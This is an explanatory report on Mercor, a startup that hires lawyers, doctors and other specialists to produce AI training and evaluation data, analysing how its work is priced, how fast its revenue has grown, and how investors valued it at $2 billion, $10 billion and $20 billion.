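# Mercor's revenue growth and valuations in the market for expert AI training data

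## What does Mercor sell, and how did a hiring startup come to sell it?

Mercor is a San Francisco company that recruits lawyers, doctors, engineers, bankers and other specialists to produce training and test data for AI developers. Brendan Foody, Adarsh Hiremath and Surya Midha founded it in 2023 as a hiring startup, and by November 2026 investors valued it at $20 billion. Most of its business comes from frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models. According to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, makers of AI models accounted for about 91% of revenue in the first half of 2026. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

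Contractors, whom Mercor calls experts, do the work. The labs buy their time in the form of written judgments, model answers and tests that a computer can learn from.

### What the experts produce

A large language model gets its general knowledge in the first stage of training, where it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. It can then continue a passage about contract law, but it hasn't been specifically trained to answer a client's question well. Developers train it to do that in a later stage, called post-training, using examples, human judgments and graded tasks. This material is scarce for professional work, so someone has to write it. Foody told Quinn, in *Organizing human intelligence to power the AI economy*, a profile published by Mercor's investor Felicis, that no large body of online text records exactly what a model should do in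 law, banking or consulting.

The simplest job for an expert is ranking a model's answers. For example, the model produces several answers to the question of whether a supplier may end a contract after a late payment, and a lawyer who specializes in commercial contracts orders them from best to worst. The developer uses many such rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a human would prefer, and then adjusts the main model toward answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback. General labellers once did most of this work. As Sacra's *LinkedIn for data labelers* recounts, labs began hiring doctors, lawyers and PhDs when they set out to build models for harder reasoning, since a layperson cannot tell a sound legal argument from a fluent one.

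Alternatively, the lawyer writes the whole answer. Contrary Research, which publishes profiles of private companies, gives comprehensive legal analyses as an example of this work. The model is then trained to imitate that answer, a method called supervised fine-tuning. Writing an answer takes longer than ranking, and each answer covers only one question.

A rubric is a scoring sheet that breaks a good answer into separate criteria, so an answer can earn partial credit. For the late-payment question, the lawyer might award a point for finding the notice clause and another for spotting that the customer has thirty days to put things right, and take one away for an invented precedent. Another language model can then apply the sheet to thousands of attempts without more work from the lawyer. In Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, Foody cited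 this kind of reuse to explain why Mercor had advertised for poets at $150 an hour. One project can combine several jobs. A Verge report excerpted in Briefly's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers* describes hundreds of people writing prompts, then the ideal response to each, then a checklist of what made the response ideal.

Reinforcement-learning environments are more elaborate. An environment is a simulated workplace or program in which an AI agent (a model that can operate software and carry out a job in many steps) practises tasks and is scored on the results. The contract lawyer's version might contain a fictional company's email and two hundred supplier agreements, and the agent might have to find every agreement that a planned merger would breach. Quinn notes that an environment has to imitate the software, set a real task and judge the agent's performance.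 Mercor's experts set the tasks and write the scoring criteria. Mercor bought imitation software from Deeptune, a startup that it agreed in July 2026 to buy.

Testing uses much the same materials, but the developer keeps the tasks out of training so that the score measures ability rather than memory. Mercor makes tests to order and also publishes its own. The first version of its AI Productivity Index, from October 2025, had 200 tasks in law, medicine, banking and consulting. Contrary Research reports that each task would take a professional one to eight hours and that the rubrics averaged 29 criteria.

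There is little difference between a test and a training product. Foody argued to Quinn that reinforcement learning now works so well that models soon master any skill someone builds an evaluation for, so the shortage is of evaluations. He may well be right, but Mercor has an obvious interest in the claim, because publishing a test that models fail is also a way to advertise the data that would help them pass.

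Demand has shifted toward designing evaluations. By September 2025, according to a summary of an interview in TBPN Digest (2025), Foody said that labs could increasingly get basic preference signals from ordinary use of their products. He said experts earned a premium for designing evaluations, which ordinary users could not reliably do.

### From interview to invoice

A lawyer who wants this work starts by submitting a résumé and doing an interview with software. Mercor's *AI Interview*, a guide for applicants, describes a session of about 20 minutes in which the software asks questions specific to the role, makes a transcript and evaluates the answers. Applicants may retake an interview up to three times, and the result carries over to any other job that requires the same one. They cannot ask for a human interviewer, but Fortune (2026) reports that Mercor staff review the result.

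Applicants who pass do not necessarily get work. In its listing for pay specialists, *Compensation & Equity Expert (Total Rewards)*, Mercor tells applicants that it will verify their background and add them to a pool. When a project needs them, Mercor sends an invitation with the rate, hours and client. Before starting, the lawyer undergoes checks of identity, credentials and criminal history, fills in tax forms and signs two agreements. One covers confidentiality and assigns the intellectual property in the work, which presumably allows a lab to train on it freely.

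Most contracts are hourly. The lawyer starts a timer in a desktop program called Insightful, which may take a few screenshots an hour to confirm that the lawyer is working. Under Mercor's *Time Tracking & Pay Policies*, the work week ends on Friday night, India time, staff review any suspicious entries, and Mercor pays by the following Wednesday. Mercor still pays for honestly logged hours if the work is poor, but it can remove the lawyer from the project. Other contracts pay for output. In its guide to contracts, Mercor says it typically uses fixed payments for rubric projects, and these pay nothing until the lawyer has finished every item and Mercor has approved the work. A project can also switch between hourly pay and a rate per task partway through.

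Mercor uses the same record of work to pay the lawyer and bill the lab. In *When you go from $2 million a month*, Mercor engineers Brazeal and Shimozawa (2026) describe the process from contract to tracked work, price, ledger and invoice. They report that project leads recorded some completed tasks in spreadsheets outside the platform and issued the bonuses by hand, and that the accounting team spent significant time before each billing cycle checking amounts across separate tables. Mercor has been automating these steps.

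Mercor also earns a fee when a customer hires someone permanently. Contrary Research cites an unverified estimate that this fee is about 30% of first-year pay. The labs, though, usually pay a contractor's rate plus a markup.

### The arithmetic of one hour

Mercor does not publish its prices. Contrary Research repeats a February 2024 report that put the markup at about 35%, but that was before most of the company's growth. At that rate, if the lawyer earns $85 an hour, Mercor adds $29.75 and the lab pays $114.75.

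Mercor's margin on that hour is not 35%. A markup compares what Mercor keeps with what the expert earns: $29.75 is 35% of $85. A margin compares it with what the customer pays, and $29.75 is about 26% of $114.75. The bill is always larger than the pay, so the margin is always the smaller percentage. Writers on Mercor often blur the two. Contrary Research itself calls the 35% a markup in one passage and a "take rate", which normally means a share of the bill, in another. The difference is worth $16 an hour to the customer:

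| Per hour of the lawyer's work | If 35% is the markup | If 35% is the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer's pay | $85.00 | $85.00 |
| Customer's bill | $114.75 | $130.77 |
| Mercor keeps | $29.75 | $45.77 |
| Mercor's share of the bill | 26% | 35% |

Gross revenue is everything customers pay Mercor, including the money it passes on to experts. On the first reading, that is $114.75 for this hour. Net revenue is what remains after the experts' pay, or $29.75. Gross margin is the share of gross revenue left after expert pay and any other direct costs, so it is at most 26% here. If payment processing and tracking software cost $2 an hour, it would be about 24%. Sacra's *Mercor*, a more recent profile, says experts receive 60–70% of gross revenue, which would leave Mercor a larger share than the early markup implies.

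An annualized run rate is one recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. If the lawyer logs 100 hours in October, Mercor bills $11,475, and the gross run rate from that one contract is $137,700. Mercor may never collect that much, because projects often last only weeks or months. The run rate on net revenue would be $35,700. In February 2025, Foody told Bloomberg that Mercor expected $7 million in revenue that month, an annualized run rate of $84 million (*AI Startup Led by 21-Year-Old Thiel Fellow Lands $2 Billion Valuation*, 2025).

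### From Indian engineers to AI labs

Mercor began with a simpler version of the same business. Its first client agreed to pay $500 a week for a software developer, and Mercor gave the engineer roughly 70% of that, leaving itself a margin of about 30%, or a markup of about 43% (Roytburg, 2025, *Meet the world’s youngest self-made billionaire*).

Foody, Hiremath and Midha had been on the same high-school debate team in San Jose. By their account, the idea came from a hackathon in São Paulo, where they saw that skilled engineers abroad, particularly graduates of India's institutes of technology, had trouble finding jobs even though American startups had openings they struggled to fill. They matched engineers with startups by hand, using WhatsApp and Google Sheets, then built software to conduct the interviews when the volume became too much for them.

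The earliest public record, *Introducing Mercor* (Foody, 2024), supports the outline. It dates the founding to January 2023 and describes a business run from dorm rooms at Harvard and Georgetown, with an AI interviewer, 100,000 people in its talent pool and annual recurring revenue in seven figures. It mentions neither India nor São Paulo. Those details appear in profiles from late 2025 onward, which agree with one another but seem to rely largely on the founders' memories. Sources disagree about when the founders left college. A company release from September 2024 (Mercor, 2024) says that all three dropped out in 2023, whereas Contrary Research places their permanent departure after March 2024, when they won Thiel Fellowships, grants for young entrepreneurs who leave school. According to Quinn, Hiremath first took a leave of absence, which may explain some of the discrepancy.

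Mercor's turn toward AI training began with a meeting in August 2023. A customer introduced the founders to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which wanted to know how they had found so many Indian engineers who were good at mathematics and code. xAI was still in the first stage of training its model and didn't need human data yet. But the founders concluded, in Hiremath's words to Quinn, that "what the human data market needed was a talent assessment offering". They already had one, software that could interview programmers and, with different questions, lawyers.

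Mercor entered the market as a subcontractor, agreeing to recruit more than 1,000 engineers for Scale AI, then the best-known supplier of labelled data to the labs. Quinn writes that the engineers complained of missed pay and a badly run platform, and that within a couple of months Mercor was dealing directly with the software company Cognition and a leading frontier lab. This account gives Mercor's side of the story and appeared in an investor's publication.

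Public descriptions of Mercor were slow to reflect its new business. In September 2024 the company still presented itself as a hiring platform, with "leading AI labs" among the employers it served, and in February 2025 Bloomberg placed it in a crowded field with the recruitment firms HireVue and ZipRecruiter. By October 2025, Foody (2025) compared Mercor's experts to teachers and the models to their students in *Unlocking human potential in the AI economy*.

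In between, Scale AI, Mercor's former partner, lost some of its largest customers. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's superintelligence lab. OpenAI and Google, which compete with Meta in building models, then cut their ties with Scale, according to Contrary Research. A supplier can see from a lab's orders which skills the lab is working on, and from its rubrics what it considers a good answer, so few labs would want a rival to own nearly half of that supplier.

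The customers leaving Scale turned to Mercor, Surge AI and other suppliers. Hiremath said that a startup seldom sees its biggest competitor "torpedoed overnight". In an interview summarized by TBPN Digest (2025), Foody was already reporting a surge of inquiries that month, but he also said that Mercor had grown by an average of 45% a month over the previous year. Meta's deal therefore sped up a change that was well under way, and no published figure shows how much business Mercor gained because of Scale's troubles.

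## How fast has Mercor's revenue grown, and what do the figures measure?

Mercor's annualized run rate rose from about $75 million in February 2025 to more than $2 billion in June 2026. Its booked revenue was much smaller, at roughly $361 million in all of 2025 and $614 million in the first half of 2026. Both sets of figures can be right because the run rate of a company growing this quickly far exceeds its revenue over any past twelve months.

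Mercor is privately held and does not publish accounts. Outsiders rely on Foody's public remarks, leaks to reporters and analysts' estimates, and these vary a good deal in quality.

### The run rate since 2023

Sacra estimates that Mercor's run rate was $1 million at the end of 2023 and $34.6 million at the end of 2024. In February 2025 Mercor gave its own figure of $75 million, according to TechCrunch's *AI training startup Mercor eyes $10B+ valuation on $450 million run rate*. That was probably January's revenue multiplied by twelve, since Foody's remarks to Bloomberg imply a forecast of $84 million for February. In March Foody wrote on X that the rate had reached $100 million, up from $1 million eleven months earlier, according to The Information.

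In September 2025, one person told TechCrunch that Mercor was approaching $450 million. Foody claimed that month that it had reached $500 million in 17 months, in an interview summarized in TBPN Digest's *Mercor hits $500M ARR run rate in 17 months* (2025). At that year's pace, Mercor would have grown from the lower figure to the higher one in less than two weeks. Seventeen months before September and eleven months before March both fall in April 2024, so Foody seems to have counted from the same starting point each time.

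The next public figure came in July 2026, when Foody posted that the rate had passed $2 billion in June. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* adds Foody's remark that it had doubled from $1 billion in four months. Mercor has not given a newer number. Riley's (2026) *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* still used the June figure in November, and Foody's (2026) *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* announced the $750 million round without mentioning revenue.

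| Date | Annualized run rate | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | $1 million | Outside estimate, Sacra |
| End of 2024 | $34.6 million | Outside estimate, Sacra |
| February 2025 | $75 million | Company statement to TechCrunch |
| March 2025 | $100 million | Foody on X, via The Information |
| September 2025 | Nearly $450 million | Unnamed source, TechCrunch |
| September 2025 | $500 million | Foody in an interview, via TBPN Digest |
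| December 2025 | $760 million | Outside estimate, Sacra |
| February or March 2026 | $1 billion | Foody, via Outlook Business |
| June 2026 | Over $2 billion | Foody on X, via Riley |
| End of October 2026 | $3 billion | Outside estimate, Sacra |

The October estimate deserves the most caution. Sacra does not explain how it arrived at $3 billion, which is more than the $2.8 billion Mercor had told investors to expect by the end of the year. Mercor may have beaten its forecast, but if it had a $3 billion run rate, it would have had good reason to mention it when announcing its $20 billion valuation.

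Mercor's revenue run rate has grown more slowly in percentage terms. It rose by about 30% a month between March and September 2025, by 17.5% a month between December 2025 and June 2026, and by about 11% a month from June to October 2026 if the latest estimate is right. The dollar increases grew, from about $400 million over the six months to September 2025 to $1.24 billion over the six months to June 2026.

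Many reports call these figures annual recurring revenue (ARR). *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026), for example, uses that term for the $2 billion. Software companies use it for subscriptions, which customers keep paying for each month unless they cancel. A lab that buys 5,000 hours of lawyers' time in June has not committed to buying any in July. The Information warned in 2025 against reading AI startups' revenue the way investors used to read that of business-software companies, and this warning clearly applies to Mercor.

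### What Mercor booked

Financial documents seen by The Information put Mercor's gross revenue at $614 million for the first half of 2026, up 70% from all of 2025, which implies about $361 million for 2025. These are the most reliable figures available because they measure money for work done over a stated period. However, they probably come from unaudited management accounts prepared for investors.

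They also make it possible to check the run rates. If monthly revenue had grown at a constant percentage rate from $63 million in December ($760 million divided by twelve) to $167 million in June, the six months through June would have totaled $694 million, $80 million more than the $614 million Mercor booked. Straight-line growth would have produced about $742 million. For the total to be that low, revenue must have grown slowly at first and then jumped.

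Foody's remark about doubling in four months helps date the jump. If the four months ended with the July post, Mercor reached the $1 billion rate in March. The table compares that path with steady growth, in rounded millions of dollars.

| Month of 2026 | Steady growth from December to June | $1 billion rate reached in March |
|---|---|---|
| January | 74 | 69 |
| February | 87 | 76 |
| March | 103 | 83 |
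| April | 121 | 105 |
| May | 142 | 132 |
| June | 167 | 167 |
| Half-year | 694 | 633 |

The March path comes within about 3% of the booked figure, which is close given such rough inputs. June was exceptional on either path. It would account for 27% of the $614 million, and the previous five months would have averaged about $89 million each.

A security breach in March and Meta's response to it could plausibly explain a slow spring. Attackers compromised Mercor's systems through LiteLLM, a piece of outside software, and Meta paused its work with the company, according to Sacra. No published monthly figures show how much business Mercor lost from the pause. Alternatively, the June rate may overstate that month's revenue. The Information describes a full month as the usual but not the only basis for such figures, and a company that multiplied its best recent week by 52 could report a higher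 number.

The same check for 2025 gives an estimate that is too low this time. Assuming smooth growth between that year's run rates, revenue would have been $314 million if the September rate was $450 million, or $330 million if it was $500 million. Mercor booked about $361 million, so its revenue must have been running above the level implied by the public figures at some point in 2025, most likely in the summer or autumn.

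### Did Mercor pass $1 billion in September 2025?

According to Forbes' *Mercor’s 23-Year-Old Billionaire Founders Grapple With Employee Fraud And North Korean Infiltration* (2026), Mercor's annual revenue run rate crossed $1 billion in September 2025, equivalent to $83.3 million a month. Forbes attributed the figure to one person familiar with the company.

If Mercor had stayed at that level from September to December, it would have taken in $333 million in those four months, leaving only $28 million of the year's $361 million for January through August. But the run rates from early 2025 imply roughly $22 million for January to March alone. That would leave $6 million for April through August, less than the $8 million or more that Mercor took in each month at March's rate. Revenue would have had to collapse in the spring, when Foody was reporting growth of 45% a month.

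Mercor most likely did reach a $1 billion rate, but Forbes or its source gave the wrong date. Foody was claiming a $500 million rate in September, while investors were discussing a $10 billion valuation, and he had no obvious reason to understate the business by half. His later remark also implies that Mercor reached the $1 billion rate in February or March 2026. It is still possible that Mercor billed $83 million in September for some very large project and then fell back to an average of about $54 million a month, which would also bring the year to $361 million.

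A similar confusion could arise over 2026. If Sacra is right about October and revenue stays at that month's level through December, Mercor will book about $2 billion for the year. Headlines could still call it a $3 billion company, based on its annualized pace at the end of the year.

### What Mercor keeps

All of this revenue is gross, so it includes the money Mercor pays to experts, which is most of the total. The only published gross margins, about 27% for 2025 and 33% for the second quarter of 2026, are second-hand. They come from *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting by 茄子 (2026), a writer for the technology outlet Zhidongxi.

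The summary is not fully reliable, because it misstates another number from the same documents. It presents the 70% increase as growth on the same period a year earlier, but the figure compares six months of 2026 with the whole of 2025. The margins look credible. 茄子 also reports that about two-thirds of revenue goes to contractors, which fits a margin of 33%. A 35% markup equals a margin of about 26%, almost exactly the 2025 level, which suggests that the early 35% figure was a markup.

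| Period | Gross revenue | Gross margin | Left after expert pay and other direct costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, booked | $361 million | 27% | $98 million |
| First half of 2026, booked | $614 million | About 31% | About $190 million |
| June 2026, annualized | $2 billion | 33% | $660 million |

The 31% in the middle row is an estimate that assumes the margin was still 27% in the first quarter and the second quarter brought in a little over 60% of the half-year's revenue. Net revenue would be slightly higher in each row. Sacra's range for expert pay would put it between $184 million and $246 million for the half-year.

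On $2 billion of gross revenue, an increase in margin from 27% to 33% is worth $120 million a year. The increase could come from higher prices, lower pay for experts, or products such as ready-made environments that Mercor can sell without paying for every hour again. The published figures do not separate these causes. The difference matters because a margin that rises because experts earn less may not last if rivals bid for the same people.

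Much less is known about profit. Mercor made a profit of $6 million in the first half of 2025, according to Sacra. Its run rates suggest gross revenue of about $65 million over those months, which would mean it kept roughly 9% of revenue after all its costs. Its staff was small at the time. Contrary Research reports that when Mercor reached a run rate of $50 million, it had 30 full-time employees in the United States and 20 contractors in India.

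Sacra relays a report that Mercor was profitable on a free-cash-flow basis in early 2026, meaning that more cash came in than went out, including spending on investments such as equipment. Cash flow can differ from profit for long periods. Mercor pays experts within days, so if labs take a month or two to pay their bills, rapid growth uses up cash even when every project is profitable. Advance payments from labs would have the opposite effect. No profit figure has come out for the whole of 2025 or for any part of 2026.

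Mercor's costs have grown. Foody writes that the company now spends three times as much on inference, the computing needed to run AI models, as on its employees' salaries. Sacra counts more than 400 full-time employees. Assuming an average salary of $150,000, salaries would come to $60 million a year and inference to $180 million. Mercor could afford that $240 million total at June's pace, but it is nearly twice what the company had left after direct costs in all of 2025. Some of the inference spending may already be included in direct costs, and therefore reflected in the gross margin.

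### How rivals compare

The figures for competitors come from different dates and mix booked revenue with run rates. Contrary Research compiled most of them, and The Information is the source for Handshake, a job site for college graduates that started selling training data in 2025.

| Company | Revenue | Date | Kind of figure | Gross or net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surge AI | Over $1.2 billion | 2024 | Full year | Not stated |
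| Scale AI | About $870 million | 2024 | Full year | Not stated |
| Invisible Technologies | $134 million | 2024 | Full year | Not stated |
| Turing | About $300 million | Around March 2025 | Run rate | Not stated |
| micro1 | Over $100 million | December 2025 | Run rate | Not stated |
| Handshake, AI training only | $550 million | January 2026 | Run rate | Gross |
| Handshake, AI training only | Nearly $1 billion | Later in 2026 | Run rate | Gross |
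| Mercor | $361 million | 2025 | Full year, implied | Gross |
| Mercor | Over $2 billion | June 2026 | Run rate | Gross |

Handshake offers the fairest comparison because its figures are also gross and annualized. It was at $550 million in January, not far behind Mercor's estimated $760 million in December. Both have grown quickly since then, and Mercor's lead in dollars has widened. A year before Handshake neared $1 billion, its AI training business had a run rate of only $5 million to $10 million. Micro1 grew from $7 million to more than $100 million during 2025. Evidently a newcomer with access to qualified people can win a lot of this work in a year, as Mercor did.

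Mercor is harder to compare with Surge, which took in $1.2 billion in 2024 without raising outside money. That is more than three times what Mercor booked in 2025. Doubling Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 gives $1.23 billion, about the same as Surge's revenue two years earlier. Mercor's $2 billion run rate is based on one month's pace in 2026, so it isn't directly comparable with Surge's full-year figure for 2024. Mercor may well be larger than Surge by now, but these figures are not enough to tell.

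### What the labs spend on human data

No frontier lab publishes what it spends on human data. The closest thing to a buyer's figure is a report, repeated by Contrary Research, that Anthropic's leaders discussed spending more than $1 billion on reinforcement-learning environments in 2026. That figure covers only one lab and one type of product, and Anthropic's actual spending is not public.

Contrary Research cites an estimate that the data-labelling industry was worth about $3.8 billion in 2024 and will grow 28.4% a year to $17.1 billion in 2030, which implies about $6.2 billion in 2026. The latest figures for the seven companies in the table already add up to about $5.6 billion, even though several are one or two years out of date. That would leave very little for all the older firms that label images and text in bulk, so the projection is probably too low. However, the $5.6 billion total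 is crude because it mixes full-year figures with run rates and doesn't account for whatever revenue Scale has lost since 2024.

If makers of AI models supplied 91% of Mercor's $614 million in sales, they paid the company about $559 million in six months. They presumably spent well above that on human data in total, since they also buy from Surge, Handshake and others, and give some of the work to their own employees and to contractors they hire directly.

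Mercor's growth is a poor guide to how fast the labs' total spending on training data is rising. When OpenAI and Google stopped buying from Scale in 2025, any project that moved to Mercor raised Mercor's revenue without raising the labs' spending. Adding up the suppliers' revenues would correct for such moves, but it can count the same money twice because suppliers sometimes work for one another. When Mercor recruited engineers for Scale, Scale's gross revenue included the lab's payment, and Mercor's included the share that Scale passed on.

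## Why did investors value Mercor at $2 billion, then $10 billion, then $20 billion?

Investors raised Mercor's valuation tenfold in 21 months, but its revenue grew faster. The gross revenue run rate was about 27 times higher in June 2026 than in February 2025, so investors paid less per dollar of revenue in each successive round. To justify the $20 billion valuation, Mercor will have to keep a larger share of what customers pay and find many more customers outside the frontier labs.

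### The funding rounds

| Round | Date | Raised | Valuation | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | September 2024 | At most $36 million | $250 million | Backers before 2025 include Peter Thiel, Jack Dorsey and Larry Summers |
| Series B | February 2025 | $100 million | $2 billion | Felicis (lead), General Catalyst, DST Global, Benchmark, Menlo Ventures |
| Series C | October 2025 | $350 million | $10 billion | Felicis (lead), Benchmark, General Catalyst, Robinhood Ventures |
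| Series D | November 2026 | $750 million, including a tender offer | $20 billion | Benchmark, Felicis, General Catalyst, Nvidia, Salesforce, Zoom, Sapphire Ventures, funds managed by affiliates of Apollo, and others |

Bloomberg reported the first two valuations, and Mercor announced the other two. The Series A sum is inferred from Sacra's figure of $486 million for Mercor's total fundraising through 2025, which leaves $36 million for that round and anything before it after later rounds are subtracted.

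A startup's valuation is the price of one share in the latest round multiplied by the number of shares, and very few of those shares change hands. If the $20 billion includes the new money, the Series D investors bought less than 4% of the company. Nieva (2026), in *Empresa de etiquetado de datos con IA, Mercor, busca recaudar 500 mdd*, put each founder's fortune at $4.3 billion if the round closed at that price. If nearly all of that is in Mercor shares, each founder would own more than a fifth of the company. Startup investors usually get preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before ordinary shareholders if someone buys the company cheaply. Ordinary shares lack that protection, so $20 billion probably overstates what all the shares together are worth.

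Mercor raised its Series B in two weeks. Foody told Bloomberg that investors approached him and that he had not set out to raise money. Unlike many AI startups, Mercor was already profitable, and it expected to make $1 million that month.

The Series D took longer. In July 2026 Mercor was seeking $500 million, and Nieva wrote that it planned to close the round that month. Bloomberg reported, according to The Next Web's *A 23-year-old’s AI startup wants a $20bn valuation*, that Mercor already had at least one written offer at $20 billion. When Mercor announced the round in November, the valuation was still $20 billion, but the round had grown to $750 million. Riley notes that the company named no lead investor and did not disclose how much of the money went to the tender offer, in which employees sold shares they already held. Mercor received only the rest. The extra $250 million may have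 paid for the tender, but that is a guess.

Nvidia is an investor in Mercor and, reportedly, a customer. The Information's *Nvidia Discusses Funding Its AI Data Supplier Mercor* reports that Mercor helps Nvidia develop its open-source models. Nvidia therefore knows the quality of Mercor's work first-hand, so its investment is a useful endorsement. But its orders also support the value of its own stake in Mercor. At a valuation of ten times gross revenue, an extra $10 million a year in orders would justify another $100 million of valuation. Neither company has published the size of Nvidia's orders or stake, so outsiders can't judge how much this matters.

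### Why the price doubled while the multiple fell

A valuation multiple is a company's valuation divided by its revenue. The table shows the multiple based first on Mercor's gross run rate, then on what Mercor keeps after paying experts.

| Round | Gross run rate | Multiple of gross | Gross margin | Multiple of net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series B, $2 billion | $75 million | 27 | Not published | – |
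| Series C, $10 billion | $500 million | 20 | 27% | 74 |
| Series D, $20 billion, on June's revenue | $2 billion | 10 | 33% | 30 |
| Series D, $20 billion, on Sacra's October estimate | $3 billion | 7 | 33% | 20 |

The last column uses gross margin to approximate the net share, so the true multiples are slightly lower. The October row also assumes that the margin has not changed since the second quarter. The Next Web estimated the Series D valuation at 25 to 33 times net revenue, based on 60–70% of billings going to contractors.

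Between the Series C and the Series D, Mercor's valuation doubled while its gross revenue quadrupled, so the ratio of valuation to gross revenue halved. The ratio of valuation to net revenue fell further, because Mercor was also keeping a larger share of its gross revenue.

Investors pay more per dollar of current revenue when they expect revenue to grow quickly. In the six months before the Series C, Mercor was growing by about 30% a month. Revenue quadruples in a little over five months at that rate, but takes more than a year at the 11% a month implied by Sacra's October estimate. The Series C investors paid 20 times the gross run rate, which then quadrupled, so by June 2026 the same $10 billion was only five times the run rate. Someone buying in November 2026 could not reasonably expect revenue to grow that quickly again.

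The multiple of 7 may make the Series D investors look more cautious than they were. They were discussing a $20 billion valuation in July, which was 10 times the latest known run rate of $2 billion. If they settled the price then, the multiple fell to 7 because revenue grew during the months it took to close the round. But all these run rates make the company look better than its average revenue does. At its average pace in the first half of 2026, Mercor would book $1.23 billion in a year, and the $20 billion price is 16 times that amount.

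Mercor also told investors that it expected its gross margin to reach 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030, according to 茄子's summary of The Information's account of the financial documents. A 46% margin on the $2.8 billion run rate Mercor forecast for the end of 2026 would yield about $1.3 billion a year in gross profit, and the $20 billion valuation would be about 16 times that.

Selling the same work more than once could raise the margin that far. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* advertises more than 50,000 ready-made tasks in over 30 fields. Suppose Mercor pays experts $730,000 to write a set of tasks and sells the set to one lab for $1 million, a margin of 27%. If a second customer buys a copy at half price, Mercor takes in $1.5 million, its payments to experts stay the same, and the margin rises to 51%. But a lab trying to get ahead of its rivals has good reason to insist on data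 that nobody else can buy.

### What the investors were buying

Mercor's growth was the main attraction for investors. The Information traces that growth from $10 million in gross revenue two years before July 2026. Comparable deals also made the valuations easier to defend. Meta's purchase of its stake in Scale AI valued that company at about $29 billion, or 33 times its 2024 revenue, and The Next Web wrote in July that Surge AI was reportedly raising money at close to $25 billion.

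In September 2025, weeks before the Series C, Scale sued Mercor and Eugene Ling, a former Scale manager, over how Mercor had been winning business. Scale accused Ling of downloading more than 100 customer strategy and other documents to a personal Google Drive while talking to Mercor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Scale AI Sues Rival Startup Mercor, Alleging Secrets Theft* (2025). In a statement carried by Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025), Midha replied that Mercor had never opened the files and had offered to have Ling destroy them. Scale answered that this would destroy evidence. The case ended in a voluntary dismissal with prejudice, according to Sacra, so Scale cannot bring the same claims again. Companies often drop suits this way after a private settlement, and the dismissal does not establish whether the accusation was true.

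Investors were also paying for Mercor's network of vetted specialists. Foody said in November 2026 that it had more than five million experts. Sacra counts over 100,000 contractors hired to date and over 30,000 working in a given week. Even if those counts are somewhat old, most of the five million have probably never done paid work for Mercor. A large pool is still useful when a lab needs fifty tax lawyers at short notice, and interviews and work records help Mercor choose among the candidates. But Handshake built a comparable business in about a year from its own list of graduates, so the network isn't a strong barrier to competitors.

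The labs' need for professional judgment is harder to dispute, since they keep paying for it. According to Sacra, a model trained on nearly 2,000 of Mercor's cases ranked first in the corporate-law part of one of Mercor's tests. This suggests the data improves models, though Mercor wrote both the cases and the test.

Finally, investors expect Mercor to sell to ordinary businesses, where most of its forecast growth has to come from. Jai Das of Sapphire Ventures, which joined the Series D, told Riley that companies will start buying expert data as open models become good enough for them to build on. Under Foody's plan, a company starts with such a model, tests it on its own work and then trains it further for a fraction of what a frontier lab spends. Adarsh Hiremath, now co-chief executive, argues that a model that scores well on public tests can still fail when it has to work with a particular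 firm's systems and policies. This is plausible, since no public training set contains one insurer's rules for approving a claim.

### Dependence on the labs

About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, all but $55 million, came from makers of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The Information warned that losing OpenAI, Anthropic or another large customer to a rival was a risk for Mercor. No customer's share of revenue is public, but if one lab accounted for a quarter of a $2 billion run rate, losing it would remove $500 million in annual revenue. At a valuation of ten times revenue, that would reduce Mercor's value by $5 billion.

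Mercor says its dependence on foundation-model companies will fade. It forecasts that AI startups and large corporations will together bring it more revenue than foundation-model companies by 2028, and that foundation-model companies will supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030. Its fundraising materials reportedly list the payments company Ramp, the investment firm Blue Owl and the bank Citi as customers.

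The 2028 forecast is very ambitious. Mercor currently earns ten times as much from the labs as from all its other customers, so sales to those customers would have to grow tenfold to meet the forecast even if lab revenue stayed flat. If lab revenue doubled by then, other sales would have to grow twentyfold. The fundraising materials show that some financial firms buy from Mercor, but a customer listed there could be paying for only a single trial.

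Mercor's sales pitch also contains a conflict. Sacra reports a theory that banks, consultancies and law firms won't give their working methods to AI labs that might automate their business, so labs go to Mercor to reach those firms' former employees. Mercor now wants the firms themselves as customers. Foody tells them that the labs want to understand how companies work, and that what Mercor learns from either group helps it serve the other. A bank might reasonably ask which of its methods will end up helping a lab. Mercor could address this concern with strict contracts and separate teams, but they would somewhat weaken the advantage Foody describes.

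Selling to more labs would also make Mercor less dependent on any one of them, though just as dependent on labs in general. Mercor has told potential investors that it already sells to younger labs such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab, according to The Information. It also plans to expand in Asia, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*, and could find more lab customers there.

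### Simulated workplaces and Deeptune

Reinforcement-learning environments could reduce how much human feedback labs buy, because software can often check an agent's work in them. In a simulated accounting program, for example, software can confirm that the agent posted the right invoices to the right accounts. Some researchers think such environments could replace human feedback in certain kinds of training.

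Mercor responded by buying Deeptune, a New York startup that builds them, in a deal announced in July 2026. Deeptune's team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications. Lazarus compares Deeptune's products to flight simulators and gives Excel, Salesforce and Slack as examples of the software that agents learn to use. Mercor says human experts will remain essential in complex, high-stakes fields such as law, where a program cannot easily tell good advice from bad.

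The purchase protects Mercor's profits better than its gross revenue. If a lab uses a training environment in place of 10,000 hours of ranking by experts, Mercor bills less for their time, but it can sell the environment again at little extra cost. Gross revenue could then grow slowly while the margin rose, and the ratio of valuation to gross revenue would become a poor measure of the company's value.

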